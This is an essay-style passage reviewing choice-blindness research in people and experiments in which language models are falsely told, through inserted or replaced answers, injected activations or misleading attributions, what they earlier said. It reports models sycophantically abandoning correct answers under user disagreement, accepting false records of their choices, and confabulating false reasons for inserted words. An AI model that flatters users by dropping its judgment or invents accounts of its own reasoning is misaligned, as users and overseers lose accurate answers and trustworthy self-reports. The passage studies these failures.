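For the accepted answers, the prediction would have been little better than a coin toss. The answers people would have failed to defend were probably somewhat less stable from the start, but by the earlier calculation, the prediction would still have been right for at least 77% and 66% of them without any alteration. On this test, then, the experiment to a considerable extent takes away a clear belief these people had, rather than only revealing that they had none.

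An obvious objection is that partial belief fits every result. If people defend their original answer, they had enough of the dispositions, and if they don't, they had too few. The account is testable only if it predicts which answers people will defend. One natural prediction is that people will defend an answer more often when they have more of the pattern of dispositions. In the first of the 2018 experiments, they were most likely to correct changes to answers that were both extreme and confident. In the second, extremeness and confidence each made correction more likely. But people who said they were more involved in politics corrected no more than others, so not everything that seems to belong to the pattern has that effect.

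If a belief is a set of dispositions, people can know what they believe only by knowing how they would respond in various situations. No single inner fact is enough. People are not very good at predicting their responses. In the original face experiments, most participants who had missed every switch predicted that they would notice one.

### Stability and access

These disagreements are easier to follow if we separate stability, which is whether an attitude persists, from access, which is whether the person can tell what the attitude is. A man who has hated opera for 30 years but believes he likes it has a stable attitude and poor access to it. If a woman's taste in music changes every week but she always knows what she likes at the moment, she has good access to unstable attitudes.

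In a choice blindness experiment, an unstable attitude can be hard to distinguish from poor access to one's attitude. Suppose a woman says she opposes surveillance, her answer is secretly reversed, and she then argues for surveillance. If she really favours it by then, her report is accurate, and the trial is evidence of instability. If she still opposes it, her report is wrong, and the trial is evidence of poor access. One undetected switch can't be evidence of both for the same attitude at the same moment, so people who conclude both that beliefs are unstable and that we don't know what they are need evidence from different participants or different measurements.

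| Result | Bearing on stability | Bearing on access |
|---|---|---|
| Most unaltered political answers stay on the same side for a week | Fairly high | None |
| People accept an altered answer and still lean towards it a week later | A false record can lower it | None directly |
| People accept an altered answer but return to their own side within minutes | The attitude probably survived | Probably poor while they were accepting it |
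| People correct an altered answer to within 10 points of the original | The attitude survived | Good |
| Some of those people say that they changed their minds | The attitude survived | Good for the attitude, poor for its history |
| People give a reason that fits only the switched face | None | Poor for the reasons behind the choice |

The third row is the clearest sign that people have poor access to their own attitudes, but it depends on measurements taken at different times. People may have held the altered view during the conversation and dropped it when they saw a clean form. Nobody has independently measured a person's attitude while that person was defending its opposite.

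The last row concerns reasons, which a person may not know even when she knows her attitude. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were wrong about what had influenced them.

In Wu's study of chatbot replies, nine participants objected to none of the switches but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu concludes that people can be aware of a manipulation without resisting it. Some of the nine may have noticed the switches at the time and said nothing, in which case they had access to the information but did not use it. Others may have worked out what had happened only when the questionnaire made them think about it.

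### The same standard for people and language models

Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Doubters often point out that models contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, or that they say one thing and do another. Smolin and Wilder (2026) reply in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that people do both too.

Suppose that believing something requires keeping to it until one has a reason to change, and recognizing one's own answer. A model that fails either condition then has no belief on the matter. But in choice blindness experiments, many Swedes failed both conditions when asked about surveillance. Anyone who uses this standard to deny that a model has beliefs must either apply it to people as well or explain why the two cases differ.

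One response is to weaken the standard for belief, as several published criteria do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four requirements for counting a representation inside a language model as a belief. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation are not both represented as true. It should work the same way across topics, and the model should use it in producing its output. Each requirement is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are not perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful.

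None of the four criteria requires a model to recognize its earlier answers. Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss stability over time, which people normally expect of each other from one day to the next. They think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation, but they doubt that it is necessary for belief and leave the question open. A person who accepts an altered form could therefore still have a belief by their criteria.

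*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioural criterion for belief similar to one it quotes from Schwitzgebel, who asks whether a model consistently affirms a statement P, or others like it, "when directly asked about P". Whether the woman in the survey meets this criterion depends on how strictly one reads "consistently". She would probably give the same answer on a series of unaltered forms, but a different one if somebody first showed her the altered form.

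Smolin and Wilder treat belief as something that helps an observer predict behaviour, much as Dennett does. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By this standard, one inconsistent answer lowers the score but doesn't show that there was no belief.

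Stability itself can come in degrees. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, take a statement P that a model believes and every other statement x that it does not disbelieve. They estimate from the model's internal activity how probable it finds P given x, and count how often this probability stays above the model's threshold for belief:

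stability of P = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) is above the threshold) ÷ (number of all x)

If P stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88. That was typical for statements about where cities are, compared with 0.71 for statements about which drugs treat which conditions. Two equally probable beliefs can differ in stability. When Dies and colleagues challenged the models in conversation, among beliefs matched for probability, the less stable ones moved further on average in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

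This measures how well a belief holds up alongside other claims the model accepts, which is different from holding up against a false record of one's own answer. But the same approach could be applied to people. Researchers could ask in how many situations the Swedish participants' attitudes about surveillance would have held up, including being shown an altered form, instead of asking whether they had such attitudes. Weakening the standard this way makes it much harder to conclude that models have no beliefs, because some inconsistency is no longer enough to show it.

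The other reply is to keep a demanding standard and point out that people meet it on most matters. Someone who accepts a reversed opinion about surveillance still knows where she lives and whether she has children, and an altered form is unlikely to persuade her otherwise. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, propose a criterion that suits this reply. A core belief is one that many other beliefs depend on, and one sign of such a belief is that a person keeps it even when she can't answer an argument against it. They distinguish core beliefs from beliefs that are merely certain, because people can be quite certain of things that little else depends on.

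That distinction may help explain the survey results. A Swede could reverse her view of e-mail surveillance without revising much else, even if she had marked a strong opinion. The distinction also fits the Argentine finding that each camp was better at noticing changes to the issues central to its own campaign.

Sokol and colleagues tested models on five statements, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They found conversations in which each model gave up one of these statements, or suspended judgment on it, without receiving any evidence against it. Models from February 2026 resisted longer than those from October 2025. The researchers conclude that the statements did not function as core beliefs under these conditions.

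Sokol and colleagues counted failures strictly, however. Each conversation had 20 turns and was run five times, and they recorded a failure at a given turn if the model gave way there in any of the five runs. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving way at each turn would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in those 100 turns. This figure is only an illustration, because the turns build on each other, but people might also do badly if they were judged by their worst moment in five long arguments. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that they did not put people through the same conversations.

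On one account, people often protect core beliefs by confabulating excuses. Participants in choice blindness experiments confabulate just as readily for answers they never gave, so a fluent defence is poor evidence that a belief is central, in a person or a model.

People would very plausibly pass on most everyday matters, but the experiments provide only limited support for this, since researchers have mostly switched answers about things people could plausibly be unsure of. The study of rule-breaking comes closest to testing things people are sure of, and people in it rejected most of the false records. Models may also pass on most everyday matters, in which case they would differ from people only in degree. Researchers would have to test both on the same topics, with the same kind of challenge, to measure that difference.

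The same challenge may be harder for a language model than for a person. Altering a person's form leaves their memory intact, but inserting an answer replaces the only record the model has. The model's acceptance of that answer is therefore weaker evidence that it had no belief than a person's acceptance would be.

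## Language models told that they gave a different answer

A participant holding a switched photograph has to remember his choice, while a language model can usually reread its choice in the conversation. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about tests of working memory, where people must remember something they can no longer see but models can look back at it. So a model that rejects a false claim about its earlier answer may only be checking the conversation, as any reader could, which is useful but is not introspection.

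If a model's choice never appears in the text, the model may have nothing to look back at. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five games in which ChatGPT had to hold a secret number for the player to guess, and each time it claimed to have picked one. When the player asked for the number, ChatGPT made one up in four of the games and said in the other that it had forgotten. Five games are very few, but the result fits Shkolnikov's account of the number game. He applies the same reasoning to explanations, arguing that a reason a model gives after choosing need not have existed when it chose.

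Researchers have used three designs, which differ in how much of the real answer they leave in the conversation.

| What the researcher does | What the conversation still contains | How the model could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the model choose and give reasons, then tells it that it chose the other option | The real choice and the reasons | By rereading either |
| Lets the model give only a label, such as "B", then tells it that it chose the other option | The real label | By rereading the label |
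| Replaces the model's answer with a different one | Only the false answer | By answering the question again, or from signs that the text is not its own |

Most of the evidence on false attributions comes from Wu, whose paper also includes the study of 50 people judging chatbot replies.

### People who compare chatbot replies

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that score well. Wu wanted to know whether the people comparing replies would recognize their own choices.

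Each participant judged 20 pairs and had to justify ten of the choices in writing, including four on switched trials. Participants reported 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%. Eleven people reported at least one switch, and another nine described the manipulation only in the questionnaire, so 20 of the 50 showed some awareness of it.

Of the 182 justifications that followed an unreported switch, 69 fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, 42 fitted the reply on the page, and 71 were too vague to match to either reply. These results are closer to those of the pension study than to the popular picture of people inventing reasons for whatever they are shown. Some participants did invent such reasons, though. One had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's name to the planet Venus, but when the page showed a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific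 and accurate".

Participants who wrote down a reason from memory may have barely read the reply on the page. They may also not have cared much about their choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would have produced about 50%. Participants did not report 91% of the switches, but this is therefore weak evidence about choices that people care about or make with any confidence.

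Wu also tested how switched choices would affect a reward model if they got into its training data. Swapping the labels on about 16% of the pairs for one small model, and about 33% for another, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. Accuracy, which developers normally check, barely fell at first. With 10% of labels swapped, it dropped by less than one percentage point in the smaller model. But the human study doesn't show that choice blindness puts wrong labels into the data, because the participants had already clicked on the reply they preferred, and the switch affected only the page where they justified it.

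### Fifteen models and a calm false statement

For the language models, Wu used 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each of 15 models chose which reply in each pair was better and explained why. Wu then told the model, in a cheerful tone, that it had preferred the other reply, and asked what made that one stronger. In a control condition, Wu used the same wording but named the reply the model had picked.

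Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time, although their real choice and their reasons for it were still in the conversation.

In a pilot test, the model DeepSeek-V3 corrected the false statement about its choice in 99 of 100 trials and accepted it in one. In that trial, it had first picked reply B and called reply A unhelpful and repetitive. After being told that it had preferred A, it named A as its choice, praised A as focused and clear, and called B a confusing tangent.

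This looks much like a person defending a switched survey answer. In other cases, though, a model that goes along may have treated the message as a request to argue for that reply, like a participant who notices the switch and does what the task seems to require. Wu's test ended with the model's second reply, so it had no equivalent of the interview in which people can say that they noticed.

GPT-4o-mini, itself one of the 15 models, decided whether each reply accepted or rejected the false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the same replies and agreed with it on 95.8% of them. The 4.2% disagreement is as large as the lowest acceptance rate among the six less resistant models, so the boundary between them and the nine resistant models is uncertain. Coding errors of this size are much too small to explain an acceptance rate of 33%.

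The gap between the 91% for people and the 1.5% or less for most models does not show that the models know their own preferences better, because the models had more information. The participants saw one reply, without a label, and could not go back, whereas the models had access to both replies, their own choice and their own reasons. A fair comparison would let people keep the page with their choice on it, and they would then presumably catch nearly every switch too.

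### When only the label is left

Wu then repeated the test with a first answer that gave only the label, without reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models. The largest reported increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six models rejected nearly every false statement with or without the reasons. Wu writes in the abstract that acceptance surges "from near-zero to over 50%", which describes DeepSeek-R1 but not the models in general.

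A model that wrote "B" and then reads that it preferred A can detect the false statement from the label alone. Wu infers that the models that got worse had been comparing the new message with the wording of their first answer, while the robust ones went back to the two original replies. But going back to the replies would show only which one a model prefers now, and the robust models may have just checked the label.

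The reasons may also help because they give the model an argument it would have to contradict, which a bare "B" does not. A model that has just written that reply A is repetitive has to contradict itself to praise A. On this explanation, some models reject the false statement because their earlier reasons make it hard to argue for the other side, not because they check what they chose. DeepSeek-R1 is an extreme case. It normally works through a problem in writing before it answers, but Wu removed this working, which left only a single letter to show its decision.

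Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak. The evidence for this is poor, because Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the choice of the dataset's human annotators and as weak if it did not. A model could easily have a firm preference for a reply that one annotator rejected, especially as Wu's participants agreed with those annotators little more often than chance. Asking each model to choose several times, with the two replies in different orders, would have measured the strength of its preference more directly.

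### Giving way to an open challenge

In Wu's remaining condition, the message correctly stated which reply the model had preferred, then said that the user thought the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Models gave way at a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models. The other two were excluded because an error in the code had combined the challenge with a false attribution.

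A model may abandon its answer when the user repeats it correctly but disagrees with it. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the person it is talking to. The model has not failed to recognize its answer, which is still in the conversation. Models that almost always rejected a false statement about their choice usually abandoned the choice when a user disagreed with it. An experiment that mixes these two kinds of message, as Wu's first run accidentally did, can't show whether a model has lost track of its answer or is deferring to the user.

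Deferring to the user can be reasonable, because which of two chatbot replies is better is partly a matter of taste, and the user's opinion is some evidence of what is useful to them. But a model that switches nine times out of ten must be giving its own judgment little weight.

It is also unclear how much of the 91.4% comes from social pressure, because the message both named the other reply and urged the model to reconsider. *Not One Belief* (2026) tests these influences separately in small models, using factual questions. When the user named a different answer, the models changed many of theirs, whether or not the user also said they were wrong. An objection that named no alternative made the answers unstable without pushing them in any direction, and repeating the question almost never turned a wrong answer into a right one. If Wu's models behave the same way, many of them may have adopted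 the answer in the message and would have done so without the pressure.

But naming the other option can't be enough, because Wu's calm false statement also named it and most models rejected that statement. Perhaps the difference is that the conversation shows which option the model chose but doesn't establish which reply is better.

Wu's 15 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were older or smaller than the best models of the time, so the 91.4% figure is a poor guide to later ones. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tested newer models by contradicting their answers to questions about videos. Gemini 3 Pro gave way in 8.7% of cases and Qwen3-VL in 64%. These lower rates may not reflect progress alone, because the questions were factual, which gives a model more reason to keep its answer. The gap between the two models also suggests that a single figure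 for how easily language models give way means little.

### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

People who believe they chose a face tend to like it more afterwards. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model similarly favours an answer because it is its own. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a supposed second model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers left its first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

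The final answer differed from the first 13.1% of the time when the first was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden case came from randomness that the researchers left in the model's output, rather than from a change of mind. A model that can't see its first answer has to answer the question again, and it would sometimes have given a different answer anyway.

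To address this problem, the researchers ran a further test in which they left the first answer visible but told the model that a different model of similar size had given it. The final answer differed from the first 33.2% of the time, almost the same as the 31.3% when the first answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model had stuck to the visible answer only because it treated the answer as its own.

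This reverses the usual deception, since the experimenters credited the model's real answer to another model. However, in the new message they also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The model may have discounted the answer partly because of this warning, not only because it was told the answer wasn't its own.

Showing a model its own answer did not always stop it from changing that answer when it met disagreement. With no advice, GPT-4o changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time. When the supposed second model disagreed, GPT-4o changed a visible answer 83.8% of the time and a hidden one 87.9% of the time.

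In a later experiment, reported in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found no advantage for answers labelled as the model's own. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. Ni took cases in which the model had answered correctly and added a note with a wrong answer, either alone or with a persuasive false argument. Some versions of the conversation showed the model's correct answer and reasoning before the note, either as its own earlier turn or as the work of another participant.

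| What the model saw before the wrong note | Wrong after the note alone | Wrong after the note and a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Its own reasoning and answer | 1.9% | 20.5% |

The same text protected the correct answer about equally well when Ni attributed it to another participant. After adjusting for errors made without any advice, the protection against the note alone was 22.3 percentage points when the text appeared as the model's own and 22.2 when it appeared as someone else's. Against the false argument, the figures were 16.3 and 15.8. The true difference could still be about five points, but that is far smaller than the one Kumaran and colleagues found.

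The two results may be compatible, because Ni's model was given several sentences of reasoning and Gemma was given only a letter. Reasoning can be judged on its merits regardless of who wrote it, so the source matters more when only an answer is given. Ni also tried attributing a bare answer to another participant, which would have come closest to repeating the earlier test, but too many of the model's outputs hit the length limit to draw any conclusion. The results may also differ because Ni used one newer model from a different developer.

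The model also kept wrong answers more often when its own reasoning was in view. After it had first answered wrongly, a short note with the right answer corrected it 80.2% of the time if nothing else was in view, but only 23.3% of the time if its wrong reasoning was too. So a model that keeps to a visible answer has not necessarily recognized or endorsed it, and may just be continuing in line with the text before it.

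Attribution can also have the opposite effect, making a model more likely to abandon its answer when it is told that it previously argued against it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer exam questions and, after each correct answer, showed the model an argument for a wrong option. The models abandoned the correct answer 48.7% of the time on average, and 55.7% when the message added that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session. The increase was 7 percentage points for GPT-5.1, nearly 19 for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, and about 1 for Gemma-4-26B.

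The message was literally true but misleading. It did not mention that the model had written the argument only because the researchers had instructed it to defend a wrong option. The model could not check how the argument had come about, because the earlier session was not part of the conversation. In that respect it was more like a person with an altered survey form than like the models in Wu's test. It had to weigh a report about its past against its current view of the question. Giving some extra weight to an argument it had apparently once found convincing would be a fairly sensible response to a misleading report. No user in this experiment said that the model was wrong, so ordinary deference probably doesn't explain much of the increase.

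### When the false answer is the only one on record

Replacing the answer removes the evidence that most of Wu's models used to reject a false statement. Kumaran and colleagues came closest to a pure test in another experiment, where they asked Gemma which of two numbers was even. It got every question right. The researchers then replaced its answer with the wrong one and asked for a final answer, again with varying advice from the supposed second model. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers.

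So about a quarter of the time, Gemma kept an answer it had not given, to a question it otherwise always got right. Some of these failures may be due to the advice, since the 74.5% is an average over all the kinds of advice. The experiment measured only whether Gemma corrected the answer, and the fixed reply format gave it no way to object that the earlier answer was not its own. When Gemma did correct the answer, it may have treated the error as its own.

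Newer models have done better with such falsehoods. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) replaced a true answer with a known falsehood and told the model that it had given the false answer. They used ten facts from subjects such as mathematics, physics and history, and followed each conversation for ten turns after the model's first response. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the falsehood, and Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 0.1% of its responses.

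This is strong evidence that these models don't simply believe whatever appears under their name, but much weaker evidence that they recognize what they wrote. A model that can do arithmetic can reject a false sum whoever supposedly wrote it, much as someone who has never stolen a bicycle can reject a form that says he has. With a preference between two similar replies, the only independent check is to choose again and see whether the result matches. But *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, found that models also sometimes disown or depart from a stance that someone else has written for them.

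### Explaining a word that someone else put there

In most of these experiments, the models had to defend or revise an answer without being asked to explain why it was there. Some models did explain this unprompted when Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered their answers as they wrote. A program replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 models that anyone can download, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, on 100 simple factual questions.

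Between 1% and 46% of the replies, depending on the model, noted that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted, although all 19 models' predictions of the next words became less certain after the swaps. Most replies became incoherent or got stuck on the odd word. Three of the models also classified the replies, and Cetoli would have preferred human judges for at least a sample.

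Replies that addressed the odd word usually gave a plausible but false explanation for it. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B, whose answer about the days of the week now contained "Rowboat", apologized and wrote that it had meant to say "That's all!" Other replies attributed the word to a mistake in the user's question. These replies resemble human confabulation more closely than most cases in which a model accepted words misattributed to it, because here the model gives a motive or a mistake as the reason for a word it never produced.

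Still, these guesses are fairly reasonable, because nothing in the conversation indicated that anyone could alter the model's words, and in ordinary text a misplaced word is nearly always the writer's mistake. The Swedish voters who found a rating on the wrong side of the scale also blamed themselves.

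## Whether a model's explanation follows the cause of its answer

Gemma explained a stray word by writing that it had meant to be playful, but a program had inserted the word. An explanation can therefore fit an answer without describing what caused it. It can also fit the answer the model would have given without interference. For instance, a researcher could write an answer into the turn of a model that nearly always prefers reply A to reply B, then ask for an explanation.

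| Inserted answer | The model's explanation | Fits the answer on record | Fits what the model would have answered | Reports the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | "B is clearer" | Yes | No | No |
| B | "That was a slip, because A is clearer" | No | Yes | No |
| A | "A is clearer" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A or B | "Somebody else wrote that" | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |

If the researcher inserts "A", the model's explanation may look like self-knowledge because it gives the reason the model would have had for giving that answer. But the explanation is wrong about the cause, because the model did not write the answer.

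Secretly switching a person's answer can expose a false reason, but it can't show what caused the original choice, because researchers can't return the person to the same state and change one thing before they choose again. Researchers can do this with a model they run themselves, by rerunning it from the same text and altering its internal activity. They can also measure the probability of each answer before the model gives one.

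### Concept injection

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly by using those it computed for earlier tokens, and the last layer's numbers determine the score of each possible next token. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. The text normally determines them fully, but a researcher can change them without changing the text.

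Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for many other words, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. The remaining numbers roughly represent the concept of bread. In concept injection, the researcher adds them to the model's activations while it processes some other text:

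new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

An injection that is too weak has no visible effect, while one that is too strong makes the model keep writing about the concept or produce garbled text.

In one experiment, Lindsey told models that he could inject thoughts and asked whether they detected one. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. The released Claude models reported none in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own reply.

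### Accepting an inserted word

In the experiment closest to choice blindness, the model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange, but injected the concept of the inserted word while the model was processing the sentence that came before the inserted reply. This made Opus 4.1 significantly less likely to call the word an accident. In the two examples he gives, it responded that the word was intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one, it then rejected its own reason as too odd and backed down.

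The full test used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies, and Lindsey measured the "apology rate", the share that called the word accidental. He compared injecting the matching concept with injecting a random other concept and with injecting nothing. When he injected the matching concept later, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word, the apology rate did not show a similar drop.

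The text was the same in all these conditions, so if Opus 4.1 had relied only on rereading it, its answers would have been the same each time. It must also have used the activations from before the inserted word. But researchers can fake those activations, and the model may then identify the inserted word as its own.

Lindsey thinks the model checks the word against its earlier intention, meaning its prediction of what it was about to say. But the injection may instead have changed the model's associations with the sentence, so that when asked, it worked out afresh that "bread" was a natural reply. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy out the sentence, but it might be able to do that even if the associations had changed. The model would be using its earlier activity under both explanations, but it would be consulting an earlier intention only under Lindsey's.

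Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops in apologies, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. Lindsey reported each model's largest drop at any layer and strength. With only 50 pairs, at least one of the many settings will often show a drop by chance, so the small drops are weak evidence. All these models date from 2025 or earlier and are a poor guide to current models.

### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

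Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts in two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most responsive layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection, though Qwen had only 30 such trials and Llama 50.

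The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of replies at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses generally had no apparent connection with the injected concept.

Even when the model named the right concept, it may not have been reporting something it had detected, because an injection also pushes a model towards writing about the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but at most layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took between about 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. Qwen apparently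 detected that something was unusual, and then either guessed or was pushed towards the injected word as it wrote.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, which they read as saying that people can tell that something has happened in their minds but make up the details. The comparison also suggests that, with Lindsey's inserted words, a model might correctly detect that a word matches its earlier activity and still make up its reason for having said it.

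### How a model comes to report an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected thoughts. They found features (recurring patterns of activity) that push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, and together these suppress the "no" features. When the researchers reset the top-ranked "no" features to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model used largely different mechanisms, in later layers, to name the injected concept.

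The ability to detect an injection depends on training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its replies reported an injection in about 42% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, the false reports nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Such training apparently makes "no" the default answer, which a real injection can change to "yes".

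The default can also hide a disturbance. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen and Llama answered "no", their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, before later layers reversed this. This somewhat resembles covert detection in people, but it is weaker evidence of noticing than a person later picking out the switched photograph.

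### Is it only a push towards "yes"?

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. According to Macar and colleagues, Godet found that injections made Mistral-22B more likely to say "yes" to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, by about as much as for questions about the injection itself. Godet later found that the model could still detect injections better than chance on a task without yes-or-no answers.

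Lederman and Mahowald found a similar problem at many layers, where Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a setting they chose because this problem was small there, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A bias towards "yes" may well explain some of the detections, but not all, because Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims.

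Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction of activity. If it did, reversing a detectable injection should make it undetectable. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often and injected the difference between their activity patterns, then its reverse. Gemma reported both injections for 23.3% of the pairs, which a single direction can't explain.

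Morris and Plunkett raise a different objection, which they call causal bypassing. An injection may produce an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. In Lindsey's inserted-word test, for example, the injection might make "bread" seem acceptable without creating anything like a record of having intended it. Lindsey's controls make the simplest bypasses unlikely. If any disturbance made the model more likely to agree, a random concept should have worked as well. If the model only needed to have bread active when it answered, the later injection should have worked too. But these results don't rule out that the model was judging the sentence afresh.

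### An answer the model might have given anyway

A model can easily disown the word "bread" when it is inserted after an unrelated sentence, because the model would rarely have produced it. An answer such as "B" is much harder to disown. If the model could have answered "B" itself, a conversation with an inserted "B" can be identical, token for token, to one in which the model gave that answer. By Shkolnikov's reasoning, the model is then in the same state in both conversations, so no question can reveal a difference, however good the model's introspection is. The only exception is when the researcher leaves out something else the model would have written, such as its intermediate steps.

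The most a model can do is judge how likely it was to give the answer. As an invented example, suppose researchers insert an answer in half of all conversations:

| Inserted answers come from | Chance that the model would give this answer itself | Odds that somebody inserted it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words, equally often | 0.01% | 200 to 1 |
| "A" and "B", equally often | 40% | 1.25 to 1 |

In the second case, a model that accepts the answer as its own is making a reasonable guess. Models can also make the opposite mistake. They usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model may occasionally produce an unlikely word and then deny that it did.

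Longer answers contain more evidence of which model wrote them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured how spread out each model's next-token predictions were as it read all the replies. Every model was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading the other models', even though replies from different models can sound alike. In a comparison of models of different sizes, this difference was close to zero in the smallest and grew with size.

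The researchers trace part of the effect to surprise. The models internally represent how unlikely the latest token was, given their own predictions, and become less certain after a surprising one. The models also largely settle on a topic for an open-ended reply before writing the first word, so an inserted opening on another topic conflicts with the one already represented in their activity. A single letter from another source that happens to match the model's preference causes no such conflict.

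When asked, models could also report whether someone else had written the start of their reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that they did this through a different mechanism, which became active only just before they answered the question. So this ability apparently does not depend on a running record of which words are their own.

### Reasons for a secret choice

Other researchers have tested explanations without changing a model's activations. Shkolnikov ran a version of his number game with ten numbered options on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their later answers were spread across the ten. In another version, he stated in the instructions that the model's secret choice was option 8, and the model then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So the models can keep to a secret choice if the text contains one.

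In a further version, Shkolnikov let the model's random sampling pick an option and added that pick to the conversation. The model later preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations were also for that option. If sampling had picked a different option, the model would presumably have explained that one instead.

Shkolnikov had the model begin its explanation with "I chose index N because" and used a rule to extract the number. His result therefore shows which choice the explanations were about, not whether the reasons were true. No reason could have fully explained the choice. A preference for even numbers might make option 8 more likely, but only random sampling can explain why one run produced 8 and another 4.

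Shkolnikov also told the model in advance that it had chosen option 8 because the number was even. When asked, the model repeated this reason. Its answer matched what it had been told, but Shkolnikov's program had fixed the option, so the model had made no choice to explain.

### The attribute that decided

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons models give with the reasons their choices suggest. They tested four models, each in a version with extended reasoning and one with little or none. Each model chose between two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and said which attribute had mattered most. If the options were drugs, for example, the attributes might be efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

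From 4,800 choices for each model version and subject, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each attribute carried:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight of attribute × A's advantage on it)

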